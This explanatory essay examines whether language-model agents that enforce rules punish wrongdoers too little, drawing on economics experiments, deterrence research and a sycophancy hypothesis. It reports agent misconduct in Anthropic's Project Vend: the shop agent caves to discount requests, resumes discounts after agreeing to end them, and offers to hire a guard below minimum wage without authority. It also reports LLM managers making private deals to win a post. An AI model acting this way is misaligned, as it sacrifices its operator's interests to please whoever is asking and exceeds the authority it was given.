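# Do language model agents in governing roles under-enforce rules against wrongdoers?

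## What it means for a language model to enforce a rule

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a large body of text to write and to follow written instructions. An agent is a language model that can also act, for example by sending messages, changing an account or moving money. Companies and researchers now put agents in enforcement roles, where they have the authority to decide whether someone broke a rule and to impose a sanction. A sanction is a penalty for breaking the rule, such as a fine, a ban, a refused refund or a deduction of tokens.

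Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, built a small workplace with such a role, made up of one manager agent and four worker agents. Each round, all five receive 20 tokens and choose how many to contribute to a common pool, which the software multiplies by 1.6 and divides equally. Suppose the manager and three workers contribute everything and the fourth worker contributes nothing. The pool of 80 tokens grows to 128, and each agent gets 25.6 back. The fourth worker finishes with 45.6 tokens and the others with 25.6. If all five had contributed everything, each would have had 32. The manager sees what each agent contributed and may spend up to ten tokens on punishment. Each token spent comes out of the manager's own earnings and takes three from the target. Spending five tokens would cost the fourth worker 15, slightly more than the 13.6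 it gained by holding back, and would leave the manager with 20.6.

Whether a language model would spend those five tokens is one case of a broader question. Do models in enforcement roles tend to punish wrongdoers too little or too much, or do they have no general tendency? The six models that Seyedin and colleagues tested in June 2026, most of them well behind the leading models of late 2026, differed in how they enforced the rules. xAI's Grok 3 managed without communicating and relied on punishment alone. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which almost always contributed as an ordinary player, rarely used the manager's powers.

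### Where models already enforce rules

Content moderation is the clearest case outside the laboratory. In March 2026 Meta (2026), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced that over the next few years it would rely more on advanced AI systems to find and remove severe violations, such as scams. The new tools run on large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). By June AI was doing half of the company's content review, Hutchinson reported in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). Meta says people keep a key role in the most serious decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

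How well Meta's systems enforce its rules is disputed. Meta reported that in early tests they caught twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60 percent fewer mistakes. In November, Meta employees told the *Guardian* that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and often take down posts that should have stayed up (Harrison Dupré, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, 2026). Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans and found 10 percent more violations. These accounts could both be true, because Meta's figures compare the systems with human reviewers and don't show how many innocent posts either removes, and the employees described their experiences without giving counts.

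Some models do only one part of enforcing a rule, which is judging whether a message breaks it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announces two freely downloadable models that classify messages under a policy written by a developer. The developer, not the model, decides what happens to the person who wrote the message.

### The steps of enforcement

Enforcement takes five steps, and an enforcer can be lenient at any of them. In a hypothetical example, a shop uses an agent to handle refunds. The shop refunds only unworn clothes, and a customer who describes a worn item as unworn loses the right to return goods for six months. A customer sends back a jacket with a stained collar and writes that they have never worn it.

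1. **Noticing the act.** The stain is visible in a photograph attached to the return. An agent that reads the message and never opens the photograph has nothing to enforce.
2. **Judging it a violation.** The agent sees the stain but accepts, without any sign of it, that the courier might have caused the damage. Its decision threshold, meaning how much evidence of wrongdoing it requires before it sanctions, is higher than the shop's.
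3. **Deciding to sanction.** The agent concludes that the customer lied and pays the refund anyway, as a gesture of goodwill.
4. **Setting the severity.** The agent refuses the refund and suspends returns for one month, where the rule says six.
5. **Carrying the sanction out.** The agent tells the customer about a six-month suspension and never makes the change in the account, or makes it and then lifts it when the customer complains.

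In the first three versions, the shop sees the same result, a refund for a worn jacket, but the failures behind it need very different fixes. Better image reading would help an agent that missed the stain, but not one that saw it, recognised the lie and gave the refund anyway.

An experiment may test only part of enforcement. In Seyedin and colleagues' experiment, the manager receives an exact list of contributions, so it has almost nothing to notice, and a contribution of zero is easy to recognise. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether the manager is willing to punish and how much punishment it chooses. A moderation test in which a model labels posts mainly tests whether the model notices and recognises violations. Good results on one of these tests are weak evidence of good results on the other.

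Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues point out in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* that an agent that only compiles evidence still makes many small discretionary decisions about what to include and how to present it. Such an agent could spare a wrongdoer, or harm an innocent person, through how it assembles the file an official later rules on. They also note that writers on past failures of automated government, such as the Dutch benefits scandal and Michigan's MIDAS system, often blame too much attention to the decision itself and too little to the steps before and after it. They examined 1,304 papers on tests for agents and found no test that met all their criteria for public-sector use, which included realistic tasks linked as they are in real procedures.

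### When leniency is a failure

Under-enforcement means sanctioning true violations less often or less heavily than the applicable standard requires. Over-enforcement means sanctioning the innocent, or sanctioning violators more heavily than the standard allows. One enforcer can do both, for instance by banning harmless users while missing fraudulent ones. Describing how often an enforcer acts therefore requires two figures. The sanction rate is the share of true violations that receive a sanction, and the false sanction rate is the share of innocent cases that do.

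Whether a model under-enforces depends on the standard it is judged against, and many experiments barely specify one. Seyedin and colleagues' instructions tell the players to maximise their own earnings. They don't require workers to contribute or managers to punish, so a manager that keeps its tokens breaks no rule. To call this under-enforcement, a researcher has to apply an outside standard, such as "make free-riding unprofitable", and state it. Free-riding here means taking a share of the common benefit while contributing little or nothing. The refund desk is easier to assess because the shop wrote its rule down.

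A written rule can leave room for choice. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, describe moderation as a form of community government in which moderators debate borderline cases, members can appeal, and the meaning of a word varies with the community that uses it. A moderator who leaves up an insult that friends use affectionately may be applying the rule exactly as the community intends. This is legitimate discretion, because the standard permits more than one outcome and the enforcer picks one of them. The room for discretion varies by setting. Public bodies, as Rystrøm and colleagues stress, work under strict requirements of procedure and documentation, so a choice that would be sensible in a hobby forum could be unlawful in a benefits office.

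Mercy is different because the enforcer finds a violation and then reduces or waives the penalty. It counts as enforcement if the standard recognises the reason and the enforcer would give the same relief to anyone else in the same position. Suppose the shop also has a deadline for returns, and its policy allows for illness. Refunding a customer who missed the deadline while in hospital counts as enforcement, but refunding one just because they asked four times does not, unless the shop would do the same for everyone who asks that often.

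An enforcer may also be unable to act. In the workplace game, a player gains 13.6 by holding back 20 tokens, whatever the others do, so a manager needs about 4.5 punishment tokens per free-rider to cancel the gain. The manager has ten tokens, enough for two free-riders but not three, so a manager facing three may look lenient when it only lacks tokens. The way companies instruct models also limits enforcement, though less visibly. Neumann and colleagues explain that a moderation policy enters the model as one instruction in a hierarchy, below those of the model's developer, and should give way where they conflict. A rule that a shop or forum considers firm may therefore be weaker than it looks. Neumann and colleagues conclude that models should only assist human moderators, partly because a model cannot take responsibility for a contested decision.

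### The public goods game with punishment

Researchers who study models as enforcers have borrowed two games from experimental economics, and the human results serve as a yardstick. In a public goods game, players choose how much to pay into a shared pot that benefits all equally. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, added a chance to punish; the article came out in the *American Economic Review* in 2000. Their 112 students played in groups of four, for ten periods with punishment and ten without. Each player received 20 tokens per period and earned

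20 − g + 0.4 × G,

where g is the player's own contribution and G is the contribution of the whole group. A token in the pot returns only 0.4 to the player who put it there, but 1.6 to the group. Four full contributors earn 32 each. If one of them switches to paying nothing, that player earns 44 and the other three drop to 24.

In the punishment condition, the players then saw one another's contributions and could assign points to each other. Each point removed a tenth of the target's income for that period, up to all of it. Additional points were increasingly expensive, so one cost the punisher 1 token, five cost 9 and ten cost 30. If each of the three contributors above gives the free-rider two points, the free-rider's income falls from 44 to 17.6 and each punisher's falls from 24 to 22. Economists call this costly punishment because the punisher must pay to impose it. Players who cared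 only about money would never punish, and others would foresee this, so the option to punish would make no difference to contributions.

Players contributed much more when punishment was possible. In groups that the experimenters reshuffled every period, the average contribution was 3.7 tokens without punishment and 11.5 with it. In groups that stayed together, it was 7.5 and 17.0. By the last period, 82.5 percent of players in these stable groups contributed all 20 tokens when punishment was possible, whereas 53 percent contributed nothing when it was not. Players were also punished more when they gave much less than the others. In stable groups, those who gave 14 to 20 tokens less than the average of the others received 6.8 punishment points and so lost about two thirds of their income. A few points also went to players who had given more than the average, so people do not punish only free-riders.

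Seyedin and colleagues attribute their rate of three tokens for one to this study, but Fehr and Gächter used the different schedule shown above. Comparisons between the number of tokens a model spends and the number the students spent need to account for this difference.

### The third-party punishment game

Fehr and Gächter's punishers had lost money to the free-rider. In third-party punishment, the punisher is an observer whom the violation did not harm, which is closer to the position of a moderator or a judge. In *Third-party punishment and social norms* (2004), Fehr and Fischbacher gave one player 100 points and let that player pass up to 50 of them to a second player, who had none. An observer with 50 points could then spend some of them to reduce the first player's income by three points for each point spent. Roughly 60 percent of observers punished at each transfer level below 50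 points. A player who passed on nothing lost 42 points on average and so finished with about 58, still more than the 50 an equal split would have left.

The second version used a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each do better by defecting but both do worse if both defect. Each had 10 points to keep or to send to the other, and the experimenters tripled whatever a player sent. Two cooperators earned 30 each, two defectors 10 each, and a defector facing a cooperator 40 against 0. Fehr and Fischbacher, in *Social norms and human cooperation*, give the results for 24 observers, who had 40 points each:

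| Punished player | Partner cooperated | Partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| Defector | 45.8% punished, average spending 3.35 | 20.8% punished, average spending 0.58 |
| Cooperator | 4.2% punished, average spending 0.08 | 8.3% punished, average spending 0.06 |

Observers spent an average of 3.35 points, which took about 10 points from the defector, almost exactly what the defector had gained by defecting against a cooperator. Since the observers had nothing to gain, Fehr and Fischbacher infer that they were upholding a social norm that people should cooperate when others do.

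The same researchers found that victims in the sharing game punished more harshly than outsiders. For every 10 points by which a transfer fell short of half, victims spent about 4.5 points on punishment and outsiders about 2. The right human comparison for a model therefore depends on its role. The manager in the workplace game resembles the victim because it loses income to the free-rider. A refund agent loses nothing, like the outsider, so a mild response from it may be ordinary by human standards.

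However, human behaviour is a weak guide to how rules ought to be enforced. More than half of the observers in the prisoner's dilemma did not punish a defector whose partner had cooperated. A model that punished every such defector would punish more than people do, but would not necessarily be over-enforcing. The stakes differ too, because punishing cost Fehr and Gächter's students real money (they took home 34 dollars on average), while a model's tokens are numbers in a prompt, which it is instructed to collect. The students also read neutral instructions about assigning "points", while Seyedin and colleagues' manager is told it has a "punishment budget", and that wording might make a model more or less likely to punish.

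### Why training might make models lenient

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to favour what pleases the person it deals with over what is accurate or right. Training on human approval can produce it. Developers ask people to pick the better of two answers, train a second model to predict those choices, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score well on the prediction. People mostly reward good qualities such as clarity, relevance and accuracy, but they also tend to like answers that agree with them, praise their work or grant what they ask, and they cannot always tell when such an answer is wrong. If they choose agreeable answers somewhat more often than the quality of those answers justifies, the second model learns to score agreement itself highly, and training makes the language model more sycophantic.

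Sycophancy could make an enforcer lenient, because the person in the conversation is often the one who broke the rule. The customer with the stained jacket, for example, would be happier with a refund. An enforcer may also seek the approval of its constituents, the people or agents subject to its decisions, especially when they vote on whether it keeps its position. But sycophancy could also lead a model to punish someone innocent in order to please an angry complainant, or an employer who has made clear that he wants culprits. The idea that a tendency to flatter leads to lenient enforcement is a hypothesis, and it needs evidence from models that actually have the power to sanction.

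### Three views

On one view, learning to be helpful and agreeable makes models less likely to punish wrongdoers, even when the models detect a violation and have the means to act.

The opposing view is that models punish too readily. *Beyond Right and Wrong (2026)* gives an example from judgments about how observers react when someone breaks a social norm. Among humans, the probability of enforcement rose gradually with the strength of the observer's emotion. Several language models reached near-certain enforcement at moderate levels of emotion, especially when the people involved were strangers or barely knew each other. However, the paper counted gossip and keeping one's distance as enforcement, and these are much milder than a ban or a fine.

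The remaining view is that enforcement depends on the institution and the model, and that there is no general tendency. The contrast between Grok 3 and GPT-4o as managers fits this view. So does a result from Seyedin and colleagues, who varied the manager's pay. Two of the six models offered private deals to win the post when it had no salary, and five did when it paid five tokens a round.

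## What human evidence says about the certainty and severity of punishment

An enforcer can be lenient by sanctioning fewer violations, which lowers certainty (the probability that a sanction follows a violation), or by imposing lighter sanctions, which lowers severity (the size of the sanction). Certainty and severity can both affect deterrence, the reduction in violations caused by the expectation of a sanction. Decades of research in economics and criminology suggest that the two kinds of leniency are not equally harmful.

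### Becker's model

The usual starting point is an economic model of the decision to break a rule. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence if it offers more expected utility than the person could get by spending the same time and resources on something else. Utility is a measure of how much someone values an outcome. If the offence brings a gain Y, the probability of conviction is p, and the punishment is equivalent to losing f in money, the expected utility is

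p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y).

A risk-neutral person cares only about the average amount of money, so the expression reduces to Y − p × f. If the alternative is worth nothing, the offence is worth committing until p × f exceeds the gain, Y, at which point the threat of punishment deters it.

Suppose breaking a rule gains a person 100. One enforcer fines half of all violators 240, and another fines one violator in twenty 2,400. The expected fine is 120 in both cases, so a violator loses 20 on average, and a risk-neutral person would obey the rule under either enforcer.

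People who are not risk-neutral would respond differently to the two enforcers. Under the first, a violator has a 50% chance of gaining 100 and a 50% chance of losing 140. Under the second, the violator has a 95% chance of gaining 100 and a 5% chance of losing 2,300. Someone who dislikes risk would find the second gamble worse, and someone who enjoys risk would find it more tempting. Becker knew that people with judicial experience commonly believed that certainty matters more than severity. In his model, this can be true only if offenders like risk, at least over the range of punishments they face, and he accepted that conclusion.

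The model also implies that, if offenders are risk-neutral, the cheapest policy is to catch hardly anyone and fine those few enormously. Catching offenders costs money, whereas a fine costs society almost nothing because someone else receives it. Becker gave two reasons why this policy might fail. Judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very high, and society may object to treating people who did the same thing so differently. Offenders may also be unable to pay. A violator who owns only 500 can lose at most 500, so a one-in-twenty chance of the larger fine costs that person 25 on average, and the violation is still profitable.

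Becker looked for the policy with the smallest total loss from offences, from catching offenders and from punishing them. That policy normally leaves some offenders unpunished, so a gap between the number of violations and the number of sanctions is not enough to show under-enforcement.

In the workplace game of Seyedin and colleagues, a manager that punishes less often must spend more on each sanction to deter free-riding. A free-rider gains 13.6 tokens, and each token the manager spends takes three from the free-rider. A manager that always punishes can cancel the gain by spending five of its ten tokens. One that punishes half the time needs a sanction above 27.2 tokens, which means spending just over nine. The largest possible sanction is 30 tokens, so if the manager punishes less than about 45 percent of the time, a free-rider still gains on average, however much the manager spends.

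### Longer sentences and more police

The evidence suggests that raising the chance of punishment deters crime more than making punishment harsher. For Becker's risk-neutral offender, by contrast, doubling sentences would reduce crime about as much as doubling the chance of conviction. Chalfin and McCrary (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence*, reviewed economic research, mainly from the preceding twenty years, and found considerable evidence that crime responds to police but far less evidence that it responds to the severity of sanctions. Nagin (2013), in *Deterrence*, similarly reported that studies of changes in police presence consistently found deterrent effects, while studies of increases in already long prison sentences found at most a modest one. Tyler (2025) ranks the likelihood of punishment as most important for deterrence, followed by its speed and then its severity.

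The early studies were poor evidence for or against deterrence. Becker relied on comparisons between American states, which showed fewer offences where conviction was more likely. A later chapter by Nagin, also titled *Deterrence*, explains that such comparisons cannot settle whether punishment deters crime, because crime rates and punishment affect each other and prison prevents some crimes by locking people up. Nagin singles out five studies as convincing evidence on the threat of imprisonment, and their results differ a good deal.

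| Study | Threat examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski | Imminent jail for not paying a court-ordered fine | Substantial deterrent effect |
| Helland and Tabarrok | California's "three strikes" law, with 25 years or more for a third serious offence | Arrest rates about 20 percent lower |
| Raphael and Ludwig | Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia | No apparent effect |
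| Lee and McCrary | Move to adult courts at 18 in Florida | Very small fall in offending, not statistically significant |
| Hjalmarsson | Move to adult courts, in a national survey of young people | Young men expected more risk of jail, with no convincing change in reported crime |

Nagin interprets the evidence as showing that severity has diminishing returns. Going from no punishment to a short jail term can change behaviour considerably, but adding years to an already long sentence changes it little. Even in California, the imprisonment that produced the 20 percent reduction probably cost more than the reduction in crime saved. These results mostly concern punishments that are already severe, so they don't show that severity is irrelevant when, for example, a forum replaces a one-day ban with a one-week ban.

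The evidence on police is more consistent. In one randomised experiment, researchers roughly doubled patrols at some high-crime places and left others as they were. Calls to the police about crime fell by 6 to 13 percent. When terror alerts in Washington, D.C., increased the number of officers around the National Mall by an estimated 50 percent, crime there fell too. That comparison is useful because the extra officers came in response to terrorism, not local crime.

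### Being caught and being punished once caught

The certainty of punishment is the product of the probabilities that someone catches the offender, a prosecutor brings a case, a court convicts, and a sanction follows. In Becker's model, it doesn't matter which of these changes. Punishment is as certain under an enforcer who catches every offender and sanctions half as under one who catches half and sanctions all of them.

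Nagin argues that the evidence for certainty concerns almost exclusively the probability of being caught, and that the difference between this and the probability of being punished once caught may matter in practice. An arrest can cost a person a job or the respect of friends and family. Police also deter by being visible, because a would-be thief who sees an officer may not attempt the theft. Neither effect depends on what happens after an arrest, so Nagin warns that research on policing does not support laws that make prison mandatory after conviction.

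This limits what we can conclude about language models from the human evidence. The manager in the workplace game sees every free-rider, so the certainty of punishment depends entirely on whether it acts, and the human evidence is weakest on that step. People may also feel little shame when software notices their wrongdoing. If a refund agent recognises a customer's lie but ignores it, the customer gets the money and may never learn that the agent noticed, so any deterrence has to come from the sanction.

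Two of the studies in Nagin's chapter come closer to this situation. In the experiment on unpaid fines, the court already knew who owed money, and the imminent prospect of jail made people pay. Nagin concludes that certainty deters only if something unpleasant follows, though the consequence need not be harsh. In the other study, Cincinnati officers made fewer arrests for minor offences after a police shooting, a riot and a federal investigation, and crime rose substantially. The officers were still in the city but were less willing to act. The upheaval itself could also have affected crime.

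### The HOPE probation trials

Probation is a more direct test, because the authorities know who the offenders are and can choose how consistently to respond. Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement (HOPE) began in October 2004 with 35 people on probation, most of whom used illegal drugs, and grew to more than 1,500. According to *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions* (Hawken and Kleiman, 2009), ordinary probation in Hawaii tested people about once a month, on dates they knew beforehand. Officers often let violations pass, then reported many at once, and the person could go to prison for months or years.

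HOPE changed several things at once. A judge first warned each probationer in open court that every violation would have consequences. Probationers then took random drug tests, about six a month for new participants. A failed or missed test led to a hearing, usually within 72 hours. The penalty was typically a few days in jail, with longer stays for later violations. The programme required drug treatment only for people who kept failing tests.

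The lighter penalties helped make the sanctions more certain. Under the old procedure, a report to the judge was several pages long and took hours to write. HOPE replaced it with a two-page form about one recent violation, and the average hearing lasted less than seven minutes. Officers could therefore report everything they found. If harsh punishments make enforcers reluctant to act, as Becker worried about juries, mild ones may make them more willing.

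In the HOPE pilot, positive drug tests among frequent violators fell by more than 80 percent in the first three months and then halved. Police arrested these participants less than half as often as similar offenders on ordinary probation. They spent about as many days in jail for probation violations as the comparison group, in more but shorter stays, and about a third as many days in prison. Some of the fall in positive tests may have come from the choice of participants, since people selected when they are doing badly often improve anyway. But Hawken and Kleiman also ran a randomised trial among ordinary probationers, under several judges, and the results were close to those of the pilot. HOPE participants in the trial were significantly less likely to be arrested at 3, 6 and 12 months.

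Other jurisdictions soon copied the programme, and by 2016 there had been at least 160 similar programmes in the United States, according to *Project HOPE* (2016), an introduction to a set of new evaluations. In the largest of these evaluations, *Outcome Findings from the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment*, Lattimore, MacKenzie and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned just over 1,500 people at four American sites to HOPE or ordinary probation, to find out whether the Hawaiian results would hold elsewhere. HOPE did not significantly reduce arrests, except for drug-related arrests at one site. Its participants had their probation revoked sooner at two sites and later at one. A separate randomised trial in Delaware also found no benefit, and a 76-month follow-up of the original Hawaiian participants found smaller effects than the first evaluation had.

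Poor execution is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers rated implementation at the four sites as very good to excellent. Ordinary probation elsewhere may also have been better than in Hawaii already, leaving HOPE less to improve. The final report on the trial, *Evaluation of the Honest Opportunity Probation With Enforcement Demonstration Field Experiment* (2018), notes that the findings were consistent across sites that ran ordinary probation differently. This makes the second explanation less plausible but doesn't rule it out.

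The four-site trial is better evidence than the Hawaiian ones on whether such programmes generally reduce crime, and it seems that they do not. It is less informative about certainty itself, because HOPE combined frequent testing, speed, warnings, consistent sanctions and selective treatment, so neither its success in Hawaii nor its failure elsewhere can be traced to one of them. Arrests for new crimes are also a demanding measure for a programme that mainly punishes failed drug tests and missed appointments. The number of people who lose their probation depends on how closely officers watch them as well as on how they behave.

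Both sets of results give some support to mild sanctions. Judges in Hawaii at first chose jail terms of different lengths, and longer terms for a first violation did not improve compliance. Lattimore and colleagues concluded from the results at the four sites that courts could respond to violations with swift and moderate sanctions without endangering the public. Neither result is conclusive, because the Hawaii result comes from differences between judges and the four-site result comes from finding no significant difference in arrests.

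### The case for mild first responses

Research on communities that manage their own resources also supports starting with mild penalties. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied groups that share fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, and found that many long-lasting ones use graduated sanctions, with a small penalty for a first violation and larger ones for repeated or serious offences. DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues, in *Learning from regulatory failure*, describe how successful groups combine penalties with warnings and hold hearings where both the enforcer and the accused can explain themselves. This is supposed to help people accept the rules and to reduce resentment, which might otherwise lead to revenge.

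DeCaro and colleagues tested part of this idea with 288 students who managed a simulated shared resource for real money. At first, some groups could neither talk nor sanction, some could do both, and some could sanction but not talk, which was intended to simulate abusive enforcement. Half of the groups then received guidance on discussing whether and why to use sanctions. Groups with no enforcement or lax enforcement soon reached moderate cooperation through voluntary agreements, but these agreements kept them from learning how sanctions could increase cooperation further. After abusive enforcement, groups without guidance tended to abandon sanctions or use them crudely, while groups with guidance coordinated them and cooperated more. The experiment is stronger evidence for discussing sanctions than for making them small.

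Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a similar approach for government regulators in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They pictured enforcement as a pyramid. At the bottom, where most cases should end, an inspector tries to persuade a company to comply. If that fails, the regulator sends a warning letter, then moves up to fines and criminal penalties, and finally suspends or revokes the company's licence. Punishing first can make a cooperative company resentful. But they argue that persuasion works partly because the company knows the regulator can and will go further.

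Another argument for restraint is that players make mistakes, a problem game theorists have studied in repeated versions of the prisoner's dilemma. In Fehr and Fischbacher's payoffs, each player earns 30 points if both cooperate. If only one defects, the defector earns 40 and the other earns 0. Suppose both players start by cooperating and then copy the other's last move. If one misreads a cooperative move as a defection, that player retaliates, the other retaliates in the next round, and they keep alternating. Each player's average falls from 30 points per round to 20 until another mistake breaks the pattern.

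If each player ignores a random half of the defections it sees, a misreading leads to one act of retaliation on average, and cooperation resumes. Deliberate defection still loses points on average, because the defector gains 10 points but faces an even chance of losing 30 in the next round, an expected loss of 15. If players ignore more than two thirds of defections, the expected loss falls below 10 and defection gains points on average. Becker's condition applies here too, with retaliation as the sanction.

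Warning everyone the first time offers similar protection without leaving it to chance. Suppose 10,000 honest customers each return two items, and a refund agent wrongly flags 5 percent of returns at random. The agent would impose about 1,000 undeserved fines if it fined customers at the first flag, but about 25 if it warned them first and fined them at the second. The advantage shrinks if the errors are not random, because an agent that mistakes a customer's dialect or way of writing for evasiveness will probably make the same mistake next time.

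However, warnings allow some violations that an immediate fine would deter. In the earlier example, a violation gains 100 and the enforcer catches half of all violations. Suppose the first detection brings a warning and later ones bring a fine of 240. A risk-neutral violator continues until warned, which takes two violations on average, and then stops. A fine from the start would have prevented both. The loss is modest if it happens once per person, but someone who can open a new account after each warning never faces the fine. Graduated sanctions therefore require an enforcer that recognises repeat offenders and keeps track of their past sanctions.

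### Light sanctions and skipped sanctions

A light sanction is not by itself under-enforcement. If a violation earns someone 100, fining every violator 110 deters a risk-neutral person. Fining only 40 percent of violators 240 does not, because the expected fine is 96, even though the enforcer looks stricter in any single case. A one-month suspension is still under-enforcement if the rule requires six months, even if one month would deter people. But if the rule permits a warning or a small penalty, choosing it does not show that the enforcer is too lenient.

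Skipping sanctions unpredictably is harder to defend. It lowers certainty without the advantages of a warning, because a violator who hears nothing learns only that the violation worked. It also treats people who did the same thing differently, without any basis in the rule. The damage may also grow, since Hawken and Kleiman point out that when violations are common, officers and courts cannot keep up, so each violation is less likely to be sanctioned and violations remain common.

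Inspections can be unpredictable even when sanctions are consistent. HOPE tested people on random days so that they could not plan around the tests, but a failed test always had a consequence. An enforcer with limited time can likewise check a random sample of cases and respond consistently to the violations it finds. Even so, skipping a sanction is under-enforcement only if the standard required one, or if the standard is to deter and punishment is no longer certain enough to do so. The certainty needed depends on who is being deterred, and the figures from human offenders may not apply to AI agents, which researchers have tested separately.

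## The view that models let wrongdoers off

The argument that models will be too lenient starts from sycophancy. Someone who has broken a rule usually likes being let off, so a model that has learned to seek approval might punish too little. Most of the evidence comes from economic games and from shops that companies have let models run.

### From approval to leniency

Training on human approval can turn a mild preference among the people who rate answers into a strong habit. In a common form of it, the model that predicts the raters' choices gives each answer a score. If answers A and B have scores a and b, it predicts that people will prefer A with probability

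1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

Suppose raters compare two replies to the customer with the stained jacket, one that pays the refund and one that refuses it, and 60 percent prefer the refund. The refund's score is then about 0.41 higher. The developer trains the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, this multiplies the odds of a refund by e^(0.41/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, a model that originally paid half the time now pays about 98 percent of the time.

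Raters might prefer the refund because the customer is in the conversation and can plead, while the people who lose out, such as the shop's owner and its honest customers, are absent. Leniency also looks kind when a rater sees only one conversation. The rater reads the customer's grateful reply but doesn't see what happens when other people hear that the shop takes back worn clothes.

This is the weakest part of the argument, because the same arithmetic applies when raters prefer refusals. If 60 percent of them did, the model would end up refusing about 98 percent of the time. A rater who has the shop's policy and is told to reward compliance with it may well prefer a refusal. Developers also train models to follow the instructions of the business that uses them, and to decline some requests however nicely people ask.

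The argument predicts the most leniency where the wrongdoer talks to the enforcer and the victim does not, as at a refund desk. A moderator that never talks to the person who wrote a post has less reason to please them. The most direct test would be to train copies of one model with and without human approval as a training signal and compare how often they impose sanctions. The evidence from shops and games is less direct, and much of it has other possible explanations.

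### A shopkeeper that gave discounts

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a 2025 experiment in which the company let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and exchanged messages with customers, who were Anthropic employees. Anthropic instructed it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

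Employees talked Claudius into issuing numerous discount codes, and it let many other people use them to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave some goods away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered Anthropic staff 25 percent off when they made up 99 percent of its customers. Claudius praised the point and announced a plan to end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Anthropic speculated that training Claude as a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to grant requests.

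Claudius was firm in some cases. When employees tried to make it misbehave, it refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on producing harmful substances. It also missed chances to please people. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. Accepting would have pleased the customer and made a profit, as Claudius had been instructed to do, so a wish for approval cannot explain that mistake.

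A second phase used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025), the company also gave Claudius a chief executive, an agent called Seymour Cash, partly to stop the indiscriminate discounts and free goods. Cash set strict rules, including a minimum profit margin of 50 percent and a requirement that it approve every financial decision.

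After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of free items halved. Cash refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests for lenient financial treatment of customers, but granted about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each of these lost the shop the full price of an item, whereas a discount lost only part of it. Anthropic thought the shop might have started to make money despite Cash, its chief executive.

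The ratio of eight to one is striking because stopping such generosity was part of Cash's job, but it does not measure under-enforcement. Some customers may have deserved their refunds because an item was faulty or never came, and Anthropic does not report how many. Claudius also chose which requests to pass on, presumably those it already favoured. The shop was growing too, so some of the additional refunds may reflect additional sales.

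Cash's record casts doubt on the easy remedy of moving the decision away from the agent that deals with the customer. Cash received requests through Claudius and had less direct contact with customers, but it still approved most requests. Anthropic notes that both agents ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses. A supervisor running on a different model, or one that saw only the facts of each case and the rule, might have decided differently.

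Anthropic suspected that many of the problems in the second phase came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to make decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice". The company knows how it trained them, so its opinion is some evidence, but it did not test this explanation. Better prompts reduced the unwise discounts, and requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before answering was among the most effective changes. If training did make the models too generous, instructions and procedures can apparently offset part of the effect. But customers had also begun to tire of asking for deals, which may explain some of the improvement.

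A larger difficulty is that asking for a discount breaks no rule. Claudius gave in to such requests, but that doesn't show whether it would spare a wrongdoer.

### Giving in and getting it wrong

The shop did face one clear violation, when an employee told Claudius that several people had taken items from the fridge without paying. Anthropic reports that Claudius first asked what they had taken so that it could message them and demand payment, although nobody knew who they were. It then tried to recruit the employee as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When another employee pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone, Claudius said the chief executive would have to approve the idea anyway.

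This response was poor but not lenient, because Claudius sought payment from the thieves and had no workable way to collect it. An enforcer can fail because it gives way despite knowing what the rule requires, or because it lacks the knowledge, memory or tools to do the job.

Supplying the missing information can help to separate these failures. Claudius and Cash were ready to agree to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Cash then cancelled the plan, which suggests that the two agents had not known the law. The discount codes are different because Claudius had accepted the objection to them before it resumed offering them. It may have given in to new requests or forgotten its decision. Anthropic lists memory among Claudius's main weaknesses in the first phase.

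Customer-service benchmarks provide more controlled conditions. In tau-bench, which the company Sierra released in 2024, an agent works for a simulated airline or shop under a written policy, and another language model plays the customer. The software then checks whether the business's records end up correct. An agent fails if it grants a refund that the policy forbids, but it also fails if it changes the wrong order while handling a valid request.

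A total score on such a test is therefore a poor measure of leniency. Suppose 20 of 100 tasks call for a refusal, and two agents each complete 90 tasks correctly. One makes all ten of its mistakes by granting forbidden requests, so it gives way in half of the cases that call for a refusal. The other refuses every forbidden request and makes ten clerical errors elsewhere. Counting only the forbidden requests would reveal the difference, but an agent that refused everyone would get a perfect score, so the test also needs customers who are entitled to what they ask for. Even this would measure resistance to pressure more than willingness to sanction, because many customers who want an exception have done nothing wrong.

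### A manager that overlooked lateness

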